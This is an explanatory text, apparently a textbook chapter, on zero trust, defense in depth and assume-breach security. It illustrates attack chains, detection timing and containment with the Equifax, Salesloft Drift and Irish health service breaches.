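Suppose a payroll officer at the pump firm opens the payroll system from home. A gateway in front of payroll acts as the enforcement point and passes on the request. The engine checks the officer's role, the login method and the state of the laptop, then approves the request. The administrator tells the gateway to open the connection. If EDR finds malware on the laptop ten minutes later, the engine can withdraw its approval and the administrator can have the gateway cut the connection.

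Rose and colleagues call the area beyond the enforcement point the implicit trust zone. Everyone in it is trusted at least to the level that the last checkpoint required. In their airport example, passengers pass through security once and then mix with staff and aircrew in the boarding area, where everyone counts as trusted. Because the checkpoint can't apply any more rules to people who have passed it, the zone should be as small as possible, with the checkpoint close to the resource. A checkpoint at each aircraft door, for instance, would shrink the zone from the boarding area to one cabin. Under perimeter defense, the zone was the whole company network.

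### Sample builds and government plans

NIST worked with 24 technology providers on 19 sample systems to show how the parts of a zero trust architecture fit together. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes these systems, which use commercial products in laboratory settings. NIST made so many because no single way to migrate suits every organization. The systems show that the products can work together in common situations, but a laboratory demonstration doesn't measure how often real intruders would get through.

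Migrating to zero trust requires detailed knowledge of users, devices and business processes. Rose and colleagues warn that gaps in this knowledge will most often cause the policy engine to refuse legitimate requests. They expect most organizations to run both zero trust and perimeter defense indefinitely.

American civilian agencies are behind even in their planning. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, examined the zero trust plans of 22 agencies. Almost all had plans, but as of August 2026 only five had addressed the federal guidance that the auditors selected. Officials at the others cited reasons including limited staff and funding, and the auditors made 40 recommendations to those agencies. Bracken (2026), in *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, identifies the five as the Social Security Administration, the General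 Services Administration and the departments of Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs. That headline overstates the finding, because the auditors assessed plans rather than adoption. An agency with an incomplete plan may have better controls in operation than one with a complete plan.

CISA added to its zero trust guidance in June 2026 with a guide on cloud services that combine network connections with security checks, according to *CISA Issues Zero Trust Guide Supporting TIC 3.0 Adoption* (Jamison, 2026). The US military has a zero trust deadline in 2027. *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026) covers a reported data breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's cloud platform, and cites experts who regard zero trust as a moving target. The breach is weak evidence for or against zero trust unless we know which controls were running and how the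 attackers got past them.

### A stolen session on a healthy laptop

The tenets cover the verification of users and devices at length, so an attack in which both are genuine is a hard test for zero trust. Suppose an engineer logs in with a hardware key on a fully patched company laptop, and an attacker then takes over the session. The problem is old. Cheswick's gateway required a code from a hand-held device at login, but he noted that someone could steal the connection afterward.

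A plain session token works for anyone who presents it, so if a system checks only the token, an attacker who copies it needs neither the password nor the hardware key. BeyondCorp also checks the device certificate and requires the laptop to prove that it holds the matching private key. Cittadini and colleagues say that nobody can clone the device's identity if the key is in secure hardware, such as a chip that uses the key without releasing it. A copied token should then be useless on the attacker's own machine.

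If the attacker's malware is instead running on the engineer's fully patched laptop, its requests come from the right device with the right token. Aurora showed that malware can also evade antivirus software, so the laptop may well keep its high trust tier. The malware then passes every check, however many requests it makes. Zero trust helps with premise A, since the attacker meets a check at each resource, but premise B now fails because all the checks rely on the same facts about the user and device.

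Zero trust still limits what an attacker can reach. Rose and colleagues concede that an attacker with a human resources employee's credentials and laptop may be able to open the employee database, but they expect a good architecture to keep that attacker out of resources the employee doesn't normally use. If a firm has 40 internal applications and a clerk needs four, an intruder who steals the clerk's session can open only those four. On a network without internal checks, the same intruder could have probed all 40. Limiting access this way reduces the blast radius, the most damage that one compromised component can do, though it helps less if one of the four applications makes payments. Rose and colleagues therefore expect attackers to concentrate on the accounts that have access to what they want.

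Short sessions help against a copied token, but malware on the laptop can wait for the next login. The policy engine may also compare requests with the user's habits. If an employee who normally opens 15 records a day requests 2,000, the engine can refuse. But an attacker who takes 15 a day looks like the employee, and the thieves in the Cummings case had two years. Detecting the theft remains difficult, but once someone notices it, BeyondCorp can put the user on a list that blocks access to everything.

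### Trust in the identity provider and the policy engine

An organization that stops trusting its network must instead trust its identity provider, the service that confirms who users are, and its policy engine. The objection to zero trust is that it only moves trust and concentrates it in a few components that are extremely valuable to attackers.

Rose and colleagues accept much of this in their own list of threats. Someone with access to the engine's settings can change its rules, deliberately or by mistake, and a compromised policy administrator could open resources to a device that should have no access. They recommend careful configuration, monitoring, and logs of every change that auditors can examine. An outage is also more serious than before, because resources can't connect to one another without the administrator's approval. Running copies in several places reduces this risk, but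 a cloud provider can still take the service offline by accident. (If many organizations use the same provider, they may all lose it at once.)

Other threats come from the information and tools that zero trust needs. Traffic records and access policies could show an attacker which accounts are worth stealing. Software agents that manage security may log in with only a key, where a human administrator would also need a second factor. An attacker might also trick such an agent into granting access.

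Google responded by adding layers inside the trusted core as well. According to Cittadini and colleagues, an attacker who stole the key that Google uses to issue device certificates would also have to corrupt the inventory to gain control, because new certificates remain untrusted until the inventory lists them properly. Google also keeps local copies of the data it uses to make access decisions, and has ways to repair the proxy without relying on it.

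Osborn and colleagues found that the inventory contained typing errors, missing information and records that mixed up two machines after a repair. Such errors usually lock out a legitimate user, but Tishbi and colleagues warn that unreliable data can, at worst, make the system more vulnerable. Premise E, that a new layer adds no weakness of its own, therefore fails here too.

Concentrating trust can still be worthwhile. A few components with a full-time staff are easier to protect than 1,300 workstations that nobody maintains, and the same argument justified Cheswick's gateway. Zero trust improves on that gateway because an intruder who gets into one application still has to pass a check at the next. But an intruder who captures the policy engine can get past those checks, just as an intruder who got past the gateway could move freely inside the network.

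### Does zero trust replace defense in depth?

Defense in depth and zero trust are easy to see as opposites because both have been explained using a castle. The Pentagon's brochure used a castle's rings of walls to recommend defense in depth. Ward and Beyer use a castle to illustrate the perimeter model they reject, in which anyone who gets past the drawbridge has ready access to everything inside.

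Zero trust is nevertheless a form of defense in depth. BeyondCorp checks the user and the device separately, applies broad rules at the proxy and finer ones in the application, and can still move a suspect laptop to a quarantine network. Rose and colleagues observe that most definitions of zero trust still refer to perimeters in some way, including very small ones around individual resources. They also say that zero trust reduces risk when an organization combines it with its existing security practices.

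Google's style of zero trust does remove one layer of defense. Google's internal applications are reachable from the public internet, so attackers can send requests to the proxy without first getting onto an internal network. Google had spent years on its device inventory and login system before it could rely on them for this. A firm that drops its VPN while its applications still accept a password alone may end up less protected than before. For such a firm, the mixture that Rose and colleagues expect is sensible, with the old perimeter kept in place until the new checks work.

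Some attacks also never reach a policy engine. Rose and colleagues note that the tenets don't directly apply to a public web page, which anyone may visit without logging in. The tenets don't help much if a fraudulent text message persuades the pump firm's clerk to pay a false invoice, because the payment request comes from the right person, on a healthy laptop, for a task that is part of the job. Requiring a second person to approve large payments is more likely to stop the fraud.

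## How intruders chain weaknesses across layers

A fraudulent text message can cost the pump firm money in one step, but intruders who want its payroll database usually need several. An attack chain is a sequence of steps, each using a different weakness, that together reach the attacker's goal. For example, an attacker might get into a laptop through an unpatched word processor, find a colleague's password in a spreadsheet there, and use it to log in to payroll.

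A common cause is a single weakness that defeats several layers at once. If the same administrator password controls the firewall, the EDR and the backups, an attacker who steals it can defeat all three. The blind spot in the arithmetic for premise B (that layers miss different attacks) was also a common cause.

Common causes and chains call for different repairs. A firm can keep one failure from defeating several layers by making sure they don't depend on the same password, list or product. A chain gets through layers that already differ, because the attacker finds a separate mistake in each. Correcting any one of those mistakes stops that chain, at least until the attacker finds another way to do that step.

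### The kill chain

The best-known model of a chain comes from the American defense contractor Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the term "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine and divided an intrusion into seven phases:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker chooses targets and collects names, addresses and other details.
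2. Weaponization: the attacker packs an exploit and a remote-control program into a file, such as a PDF.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target by email, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the exploit runs the attacker's code on the victim's machine.
5. Installation: the code installs a backdoor, which gives lasting access.
6. Command and control: the machine contacts a server, through which the attacker can now operate it.
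7. Actions on objectives: the attacker copies data, does damage or moves on to other machines.

For each phase they list controls that could detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive or destroy the attack. At the exploitation phase, for instance, monitoring software on the machine can detect the exploit and a patch can deny it. (They left the "destroy" column empty.)

The central claim of the intrusion kill chain model is that an attacker has to complete every phase, so "just one mitigation" breaks the chain. Suppose a firm has a 20% chance of stopping an intruder at each of the five phases from delivery onward. If those chances are independent, the firm stops about 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of attempts, even though each control is weak. The probabilities multiply as they do for other independent layers, but here the layers act at successive stages of the attack.

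Security people often say the opposite, that a defender must succeed every time and an attacker only once. Both statements are true, because an attacker must get through every phase of an attempt but needs only one attempt to succeed. In the example, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 98%.

Hutchins and colleagues reply that the attempts aren't independent, because a defender can learn from each one. They describe three emails sent to Lockheed Martin employees in March 2009. The first, about an aeronautics conference, went to five people. Its PDF attachment exploited a flaw that Adobe had announced but would not patch for another week. Analysts detected the email and recorded its features, including the sender's address, how the attacker had disguised the malware, and the backdoor inside. An email the next day had a new subject and came through a different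 internet address, but the defenders blocked it because it used the same sender's address and malware.

The third email, on March 23, had a new sender, new recipients and a PowerPoint file. The file exploited a flaw that Microsoft didn't know about and didn't patch until May. But the attacker had connected from the same internet address as on March 4 and included the same backdoor in the file, and the defenders stopped this email as well.

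The third email is good evidence for layering, because patching can't stop a new exploit but defenders can still recognize a familiar backdoor. It also shows how much the defense depended on the attacker's habits. Hutchins and colleagues argue that intruders have to reuse tools and infrastructure to keep their operations economical. An intruder who could cheaply replace everything would have left these analysts nothing to recognize. And because the company chose the case to illustrate its method, we can't use it to judge how often the method fails.

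### ATT&CK

The kill chain suits an attacker who emails malware and then operates it from outside, but it is vague about what comes after the first foothold. In the Aurora attacks, its seventh phase would cover everything from seeking wider rights on the Windows network to stealing source code.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the American government, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalog of attacker behavior from real intrusions. ATT&CK groups techniques under tactics, which are the attacker's immediate purposes, such as gaining initial access, obtaining credentials, moving laterally or getting data out. The tactics have no required order, so an intrusion may skip some and return to others several times.

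Security teams use the catalog to mark which techniques their tools can detect and to find the gaps. But they may mark a technique as covered when their tools detect only some uses of it. One technique, the use of valid accounts, includes any login with genuine credentials. A team with an alert for logins from unfamiliar countries might mark it as covered, although the alert would miss an attacker who logs in from a nearby city. The team also can't tell from the catalog which sequence of techniques would get an intruder to payroll.

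### Costs in an attack graph

An attack graph shows how an intruder can chain weaknesses across layers. Its nodes are positions an attacker can hold, such as control of a certain laptop, and its arrows are the steps from one position to the next. If each step is scored by the effort it takes, the attacker's best route is the path with the least total effort.

Suppose three routes lead to the pump firm's payroll data, with costs in days of an attacker's work:

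- Laptop route: phish the clerk (2), get from the laptop to the file server (3), get from the file server to payroll (2). Total 7.
- Website route: break into the web server (4), get to the file server (2), get from there to payroll (2). Total 8.
- Supplier route: break into the company that maintains the payroll software (6), use its remote connection to payroll (3). Total 9.

The firm can afford improvements that add eight days of work in all.

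| Where the firm adds eight days | Laptop route | Website route | Supplier route | Cheapest route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Phishing the clerk | 15 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| From the file server to payroll | 15 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| Five days from the file server to payroll, three on the supplier's connection | 12 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| A second login factor on payroll itself, for everyone | 15 | 16 | 17 | 15 |

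Much better protection against phishing doubles the time the laptop route takes, but it delays the attacker by only one day because the attacker switches to the website. Strengthening the step that two routes share adds a delay of two days. An improvement has its full effect only when every route passes through the improved step, which restates premise A.

Real attackers don't have the graph. They try what they know, and may take a difficult route because they found it first. The graph is also incomplete, because it contains only the flaws and connections defenders know about, and its difficulty scores are guesses. A flaw that nobody has listed can suddenly add an easy route. I would trust such a graph to show that a planned control covers only one of several routes, but I would give little weight to the total difficulty it assigns to each route.

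CISA's red-team test of the infrastructure organization that had relied too heavily on EDR took much the same course. According to the agency's November 2024 account, the team started with phishing. An employee ran the malicious files, but a technical control stopped them. The team then found a web shell, a small program for running commands on a server from outside, which a third party had left after an earlier security assessment. From that server, the team moved through the zone between the internet and the internal network, took over the organization's Windows domain and reached several sensitive business systems.

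The anti-phishing control worked, but the team found another way in. The web shell is an awkward case for premise E, that a new layer adds no weakness of its own, because it was left over from an effort to improve security. Premise D requires that the defender notice and act, but staff found evidence of the team's early activity and failed to act on it promptly. CISA also found that the organization's leaders had given low priority to a vulnerability that their own security team had identified.

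### Equifax, 2017

In 2017, intruders took personal data on at least 145.5 million people from Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018) reconstructs the intrusion from interviews, Equifax's documents and its consultant's analysis, but GAO did not independently test the company's controls.

The attackers came in through an Equifax website where consumers could dispute errors in their credit reports. The site ran Apache Struts, a common framework for building web applications. On March 8 the government's computer emergency team published a warning about a serious flaw in Struts. Two days later someone scanned Equifax's systems and found the flaw, and the theft began on May 13.

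| What the attackers did | Control that should have stopped or limited it | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited the Struts flaw | Patching | Equifax forwarded the warning to an out-of-date list, so it never reached the people responsible for the patch |
| Exploited the Struts flaw | Vulnerability scan | Equifax scanned its network a week after the warning, but the scan missed the flaw on this website |
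| Sent commands and took out data through encrypted connections | Network inspection device | Its digital certificate had expired, so encrypted traffic passed without inspection |
| Found logins for other databases | Encryption of stored credentials | Equifax had stored the usernames and passwords unencrypted |
| Moved from the website's 3 databases to 48 unrelated ones | Segmentation | Equifax had not isolated the databases from one another |
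| Ran about 9,000 queries | Limits on the frequency of queries | Equifax had set none |

Not every mitigation on this list would have broken the chain by itself. The patch would have kept the attackers out by this route. Segmentation would have limited them to three databases, which still held personal data. Limits on queries would have slowed them down and might have drawn attention to them.

Once the inspection device's certificate expired, the device let encrypted traffic through uninspected. The website kept working normally, so nobody had a reason to look. If the device had blocked whatever it couldn't inspect, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would suggest, the website would have broken and someone would probably have renewed the certificate that day. Companies avoid this setting because they don't want an administrative mistake to take a public service offline,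 so they need some other way to notice the mistake. When an administrator renewed the certificate on July 29, about 76 days after the theft began, signs of the intrusion appeared.

Equifax had lost this layer long before the breach. GAO says the certificate had lapsed about ten months earlier, while the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) puts the lapse at 19 months.

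The committee also found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, 79 of them for monitoring business-critical domains, and that it lacked clear lines of authority over its computer systems. These findings complicate the distinction between a chain of weaknesses and a common cause. The attackers encountered a series of different technical weaknesses, but the stale mailing list, the incomplete scan and the expired certificates all seem to have resulted from the lack of a reliable record of what the company was running and who was responsible for it. Buying each layer from a different maker would not have helped with that, because even well-chosen products can all deteriorate together if the same overstretched department maintains them.

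In hindsight, the Equifax breach was "entirely preventable", as the committee said. The flaw left systems at risk for 145 days, according to committee staff quoted in IT World Canada's *Congress report*. It is less clear whether anyone at Equifax in March 2017 could have singled out this server from all the others that needed attention.

### Salesloft Drift, 2025

Drift is an AI chatbot from Salesloft that companies put on their websites. Many of them connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The connection used an OAuth token, a credential that lets one application use another on a customer's behalf without a password.

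According to the incident updates on Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker had access to the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, from March to June 2025. The attacker downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The attacker then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other applications.

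Identifying the controls that should have stopped these stages is partly guesswork, because Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account, as CyberScoop pointed out. Salesloft and the security firm Mandiant removed personal access tokens and outside collaborators as ways into GitHub, and replaced secrets they found in the code. Salesloft also tightened login for privileged users, shortened sessions, cut privileges and improved its logs. These repairs are only weak evidence about the cause, since a company may respond to a breach by adding protections that would have made no difference. The separation between Drift and the main Salesloft application was one layer that apparently worked. Mandiant confirmed that the two were technically separate and found only limited reconnaissance in the main application.

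In the last stage, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many customers' Salesforce accounts between August 8 and 18, according to Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. The attacker did not need a flaw in Salesforce's own software. Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

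Cloudflare (2025), a large internet infrastructure company, published a timeline of the attack. The attacker logged in with the stolen credential on August 12 and over the next few days counted records and checked how much data a user could request. On August 17 the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job. Salesloft cut Drift's connections to Salesforce on August 20, and Cloudflare learned on August 23 that it was a victim.

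Most stages of the kill chain did not take place at Cloudflare. The company received no malicious file, and nobody exploited a flaw or installed a backdoor there, so email filters, patches and EDR had nothing to stop. Least privilege could have helped, because a chatbot that lets visitors contact the company probably doesn't need to export every support case. Cloudflare now recommends auditing what such applications can reach, restricting the internet addresses they can connect from, and watching for large exports.

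Larsen and colleagues judge that the attacker mainly wanted credentials and searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys. Each theft could therefore be the first step in another chain. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen support cases, where customers had pasted them while asking for help. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

### The customers who escaped

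The theft at Salesloft was a common cause of failure for 700 customers, since one supplier's failure opened all their accounts. But it affected some customers more than others.

Okta, which sells login software, had connected Drift to Salesforce. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that the attacker tried a stolen token against its account and failed, because Okta accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. Sophos (2025), a security company, used Drift but had never connected it to Salesforce, which greatly reduced its exposure. Its Secureworks business had shut down its Drift installation and the associated connections in April. SpyCloud was no longer a Salesloft customer but still lost data. Trend Micro infers that nobody had deactivated SpyCloud's token.

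One step in the attack graph was not possible at Sophos, and Secureworks had removed it from its own systems. SpyCloud presumably thought it had removed the step too. The step was still possible at Okta, but Okta had made it harder.

Okta's control relied on network location, but it was consistent with zero trust, which rules out only treating location as sufficient, because Okta also required a valid token. Stealing a token doesn't give an attacker an approved address, so the two checks fail on different attacks, as premise B requires. An attacker operating from inside Drift's own cloud servers might have passed both. Tokens can also be tied to a cryptographic key on the client's machine, similar to BeyondCorp's device certificates, so that a copy is useless elsewhere.

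To use this control, Okta had to route its employees through a private network with fixed addresses, and it says many software suppliers don't offer such restrictions. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes a second attack, in late October, in which attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another application that connects to Salesforce. Okta was also a Gainsight customer and again lost nothing. Okta sells products that enforce several of the controls it recommends, so it has an interest in this story. But the address restriction is a Salesforce setting, and both Drift and Gainsight had published the addresses customers needed for it.

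### What breach data leave out

Statistics on initial access cover only the first step of each chain. In Verizon's 2026 report, the share of breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability rose from 20% to 31%. The data cover more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break (2026). Help Net Security notes that stolen credentials are no longer the most common starting point, for the first time in the report's 19-year history. Their share fell to 13%, partly because Verizon now separately counts pretexting, which means deceiving someone with an invented story.

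The increase in exploitation is large enough to take seriously, but these figures are shares of successful attacks, so they depend on the defenses as well as on what attackers try. Suppose attackers send a group of firms 10,000 phishing emails and make 1,000 attempts to exploit vulnerabilities. Email defenses stop all but 0.1% of the phishing, which leaves 10 breaches. Patching and firewalls stop all but 3% of the exploits, which leaves 30. Exploits then account for 75% of breaches, although attackers tried phishing ten times as often. If a firm dropped its email filter because of that 75%, more phishing would succeed.

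The categories also depend on whose breach one is counting. The same attacker breached Salesloft and Cloudflare, but Cloudflare's breach began with a stolen credential, while Salesloft's began in a way the company hasn't disclosed.

This problem is worse in case histories. If a stack of layers stops 99 attacks in 100, investigators write long reports about the one that got through, in which every layer failed. Someone who read only such reports would conclude that layers always fail together. We therefore can't use the Equifax breach to estimate the miss rate of a patching program or how often patching and segmentation fail on the same attack. The breach is still useful as an example of how a layer can fail, such as by lapsing without anyone noticing.

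Hutchins and colleagues wanted defenders to study the attacks they had stopped as carefully as the ones that had succeeded. If a filter blocks an email because it recognizes the sender, analysts should still examine the attachment, because it may contain an exploit that the next sender will use. Few companies publish the results, and many blocked attempts go unnoticed. Okta found the failed logins only when it searched its records after hearing about the theft at Salesloft.

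## Assume breach: detection, containment and recovery

Assuming breach means designing and running a system as if an attacker were already inside part of it. A firm that does this has to work out how its staff would find the intruder, how far the intruder could get before then, and how the business would recover.

Zero trust, as NIST describes it, similarly treats the network as already compromised, but it is a rule for granting access. The pump firm could check every request to payroll and still have nobody to read its alerts and no way to restore the data.

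Defenders who assume a breach still try to keep attackers out. Microsoft's *Lessons Learned* advises continuing the preventive work of past decades but adds that this work is not enough.

### From the NSA to Microsoft's red team

Some security specialists came to this view in the late 1990s. In *A Personal Message from the Author*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier describes realizing in April 1999 that detection and response mattered as much as prevention.

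A decade later, the NSA also said publicly that it assumed breaches would happen. Debora Plunkett, who headed the directorate that protects national security networks, told a conference on December 16, 2010 that the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in", according to eWeek. She also expected the most sophisticated intruders to go unnoticed. Help Net Security's *NSA considers its networks compromised* lists the agency's response as standardization, constant auditing and new sensors. An analyst at the research firm Securosis found the thought of planning such a strategy "mind-boggling" and guessed that it must rely on compartments and recovery.

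Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, saw nothing new in Plunkett's remarks, because layered security had always allowed for breaches. That is a fair point about design. The pump firm would have no reason to segment its network if it expected the firewall to stop every intruder. But a firm can have all the right controls without ever finding out whether its staff would notice an intruder.

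Under the assume-breach strategy that Microsoft announced in *Red Teaming* (2014), a full-time red team uses the methods of real intruders to attack the live cloud systems that customers use, and a separate blue team tries to detect and stop it. Shinder (2016), in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, explains that the company uses the results to find gaps in detection and response and to decide where to spend money.

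### The time-based rule

Premise D, that getting past one layer gives the defender a chance to notice and act, depends on how long everything takes. The security writer Winn Schwartau expressed the condition as a formula:

P > D + R

P is how long protection keeps the attacker from the goal, D is how long the defender takes to detect the attack, and R is how long the defender takes to respond. If P is greater than D + R, the defender stops the attack before it succeeds.

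Schwartau's example is a jewelry store. A plate glass window gives no protection against a hammer, so P is zero. The alarm detects the break-in within a second and the police take about two minutes to arrive, so the robbers have 121 seconds to steal. Nobody knows how long a computer network's firewall will hold against a new attack, so Schwartau cautiously sets P to zero again, and the network is exposed for D + R. If detection takes ten seconds, notifying someone takes two minutes, that person needs five minutes to reach a keyboard and the fix takes two more, the network is exposed for 9 minutes and 10 seconds.

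Setting P to zero is too pessimistic for a network with internal layers, because an intruder must still get through them after breaking in. For example, an attacker who took over the clerk's laptop at the pump firm at ten in the morning would still have to get from there to the payroll data.

| Step | Attacker working by hand | Attacker with prepared tools |
|---|---|---|
| Search the laptop for passwords | 40 minutes | 4 minutes |
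| Get to the file server | 60 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Get to payroll and copy the data | 80 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Total (P) | 180 minutes | 30 minutes |

EDR raises an alert after 10 minutes, and an analyst takes another 20 to read it and recognize an attack, so D is 30 minutes. Isolating the laptop and blocking the stolen accounts takes 45 more, so the defenders finish after 75 minutes. At that point, the attacker working by hand is still trying to reach the file server and gets nothing. The attacker with prepared tools left with the payroll data 45 minutes earlier. Both attackers faced the same controls with the same miss rates.

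The firm could stop the faster attacker by letting EDR isolate the laptop without waiting for the analyst. If that takes one minute from the alert, the laptop goes offline at minute 11, a minute before the attacker reaches the file server. But each false alarm would also cut off an employee. Outside working hours, even the slower attacker can succeed. If the slower attack begins at two in the morning and nobody reads the alert until nine, D alone is seven hours.

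Delay helps the defender only if it comes after an alert. An obstacle that delays the attacker by an hour before anything raises an alarm adds an hour to both P and D. The same obstacle between the file server and payroll would give the analyst an extra hour to respond. This is a reason to put sensitive detectors near the edge of the network and time-consuming obstacles near the data.

Little data exists on whether defenders discover real intrusions before attackers steal data. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, searched a public database of disclosed breaches and found 1,795 that involved malware or hacking. Only 150 entries gave an exact time to discovery, which averaged 198 days. Five gave an exact time to the first theft of data, and four gave both. In all four, the theft began before the discovery. In one of them, the theft began after two days and the discovery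 came after fifteen. Like other breach data, these records mostly leave out attacks that defenders stopped, so they can't show how often defenders are fast enough.

### Slowing, finding and removing an intruder

Segmentation increases the time an attacker needs (P), because each boundary between zones adds a step. Most other assume-breach measures shorten detection time (D) or response time (R), or limit the damage when the defender responds too late.

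Logs record what users and programs did. If someone examines them, they help a firm detect an intruder sooner and establish afterward what the intruder took. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the yearly review from Google's incident-response business, describes a backdoor called BRICKSTORM that stayed in victims' networks for an average of 393 days. A firm that keeps its logs for the usual 90 days can't trace how such an intruder got in, and may have to tell its customers to expect the worst. Intruders also erase logs, so Mandiant recommends copying them to a central store immediately and raising an alert whenever a machine unexpectedly stops sending them.

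A decoy is an account, file or machine that has no legitimate use. The pump firm might leave a spreadsheet of false administrator passwords on its file server. No employee needs those passwords, so a login attempt with one of them almost certainly comes from an intruder or a curious colleague. Decoys therefore produce few false alarms, but they miss any attacker who doesn't touch them. Schwartau, writing in Times Higher Education, suggested luring an already detected hacker into a decoy, or "honey pot", and tracing them from there. That can reveal more about the attacker, but it delays evicting them, so the honey pot has to be well separated from everything of value.

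Responding to a breach usually includes revoking credentials, because cleaning a compromised laptop achieves little if the attacker still has a working password. Changing passwords may not be enough. Mandiant has seen intruders issue themselves certificates and create administrator accounts that still work afterward.

Backups let a firm recover after an attacker has encrypted or destroyed its data. Ransomware groups know this, and Mandiant reports that they now hunt for backups and delete or encrypt them. If the pump firm's domain administrator can delete the backups, so can anyone who steals that administrator's login. At least one copy should be offline or in a form that nobody can alter, and the firm should practice restoring from it.

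Rehearsal shortens R by revealing problems that a firm can fix before a real breach. During an exercise, the firm may discover that the only person allowed to disconnect the order system is on holiday, or that the emergency phone list is stored on the server it has just switched off.

### Dwell time and breakout time

Dwell time is how long an intruder is in a network before being detected. Mandiant puts the median at 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities. CrowdStrike (2026) defines breakout time as the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another system. Its average for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes. CrowdStrike calls this a 65% increase in speed, which implies an average of about 48 minutes a year earlier. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds,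 and in another intrusion data theft began within four minutes.

Fourteen days is about 700 times as long as 29 minutes, but that ratio is weak evidence of how often defenders lose, because the two figures come from different sets of intrusions, one is a median and the other an average, and breakout is usually an early step toward the attacker's goal. A team that took Schwartau's 9 minutes and 10 seconds would be in time for the average breakout but too late for the four-minute theft.

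Dwell time covers only intrusions that someone found and asked Mandiant to investigate. It also ends when the victim learns of the attack, even if the attacker is the one who tells them. That happened in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, so dwell time would fall if ransomware groups worked faster. Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to long espionage and North Korean cases, so the rise may reflect a different mix of attackers more than worse detection. More encouragingly for defenders, organizations were the first to discover the intrusion in 52% of investigations, up from 43%.

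Breakout time doesn't apply to attacks in which the intruder never moves to another machine. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes such attacks by a group that persuades employees by telephone to give up access to their accounts, then takes data from cloud applications in under five minutes.

Both companies sell help against fast or hidden attackers, and a record of 27 seconds is good advertising for automated defense, but their figures come from many real cases. Mandiant's most worrying figure is the median time between one criminal group breaking into a network and passing the access to another. It fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A firm can no longer count on having several hours between a minor infection and a serious one, although the second group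 may still wait before using its access.

### Ireland's health service, 2021

The Health Service Executive (HSE) runs Ireland's public health services. In May 2021, criminals encrypted most of its computer systems with Conti ransomware. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review that the HSE's board commissioned, traces the attack to March 18, when an employee opened a malicious Excel file. The antivirus software on that workstation had not been updated for more than a year, but it raised an alert within two weeks, and other warnings followed.

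| Date | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| March 31 | Antivirus software detected two tools that ransomware groups often use on the infected workstation | The software was in monitor mode, so it let them run, and nobody investigated |
| May 7 | The software detected one of the tools, Cobalt Strike, on six servers | The HSE did not notice until its security supplier wrote on May 12 |
| May 10 | A hospital asked its own supplier about Cobalt Strike alerts | The supplier called the risk low, and the hospital did not investigate |
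| May 12 | The HSE's supplier emailed about alerts on two servers | The HSE ran antivirus scans |
| May 12, late evening | Beaumont Hospital in Dublin reported an attack that seemed to come from the HSE | The HSE looked into it the next day and wrongly concluded that Beaumont was the source |
| May 13 | The supplier reported unhandled threats on at least 16 systems | The security team asked for the servers to be restarted |

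The attackers started the encryption at about one in the morning on May 14. They had taken 57 days, which is slow by the standards of 2026, with no significant activity for five weeks in the middle. Even Beaumont's late warning came about 25 hours before the encryption. The protection time (P) was ample and the software's share of the detection time (D) was short, but nobody understood what the alerts meant. PwC attributes this to a lack of expertise and the absence of a procedure for handling such an incident. The HSE had about 15 people in security roles for more than 70,000 devices.

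The case also shows how misleading detection statistics can be. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, observes that the HSE learned of its breach after 57 days, significantly earlier than the international average of 207, but the HSE learned of it because its systems stopped working.

Two organizations did act on their alerts. Beaumont called in an incident-response company, reset 4,500 passwords and changed its firewall settings. The Department of Health heard from its monitoring service on May 13 and had EDR on most of its machines before the ransomware arrived the next day, and the EDR blocked it almost everywhere. PwC thinks the HSE would probably have prevented the widespread encryption if it had responded in the same way. The other two had a somewhat easier task, because the attackers reached them only on May 11 and each had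 a far smaller network to search. But all three faced the same attackers in the same week, and incident reports rarely allow such a close comparison.

Containment and recovery were weak as well. The national health network was largely unsegmented, and its systems accepted one another's logins, so the attackers spread into seven hospitals. To stop them, the HSE switched off all its systems, including those the ransomware had not touched. Five radiotherapy centers stopped treatment, and staff went back to pen and paper. The HSE had no list of which systems to restore first and no offline copies of its network diagrams. The ransomware had also encrypted the server that collected antivirus alerts, so investigators could not reconstruct what staff might have seen.

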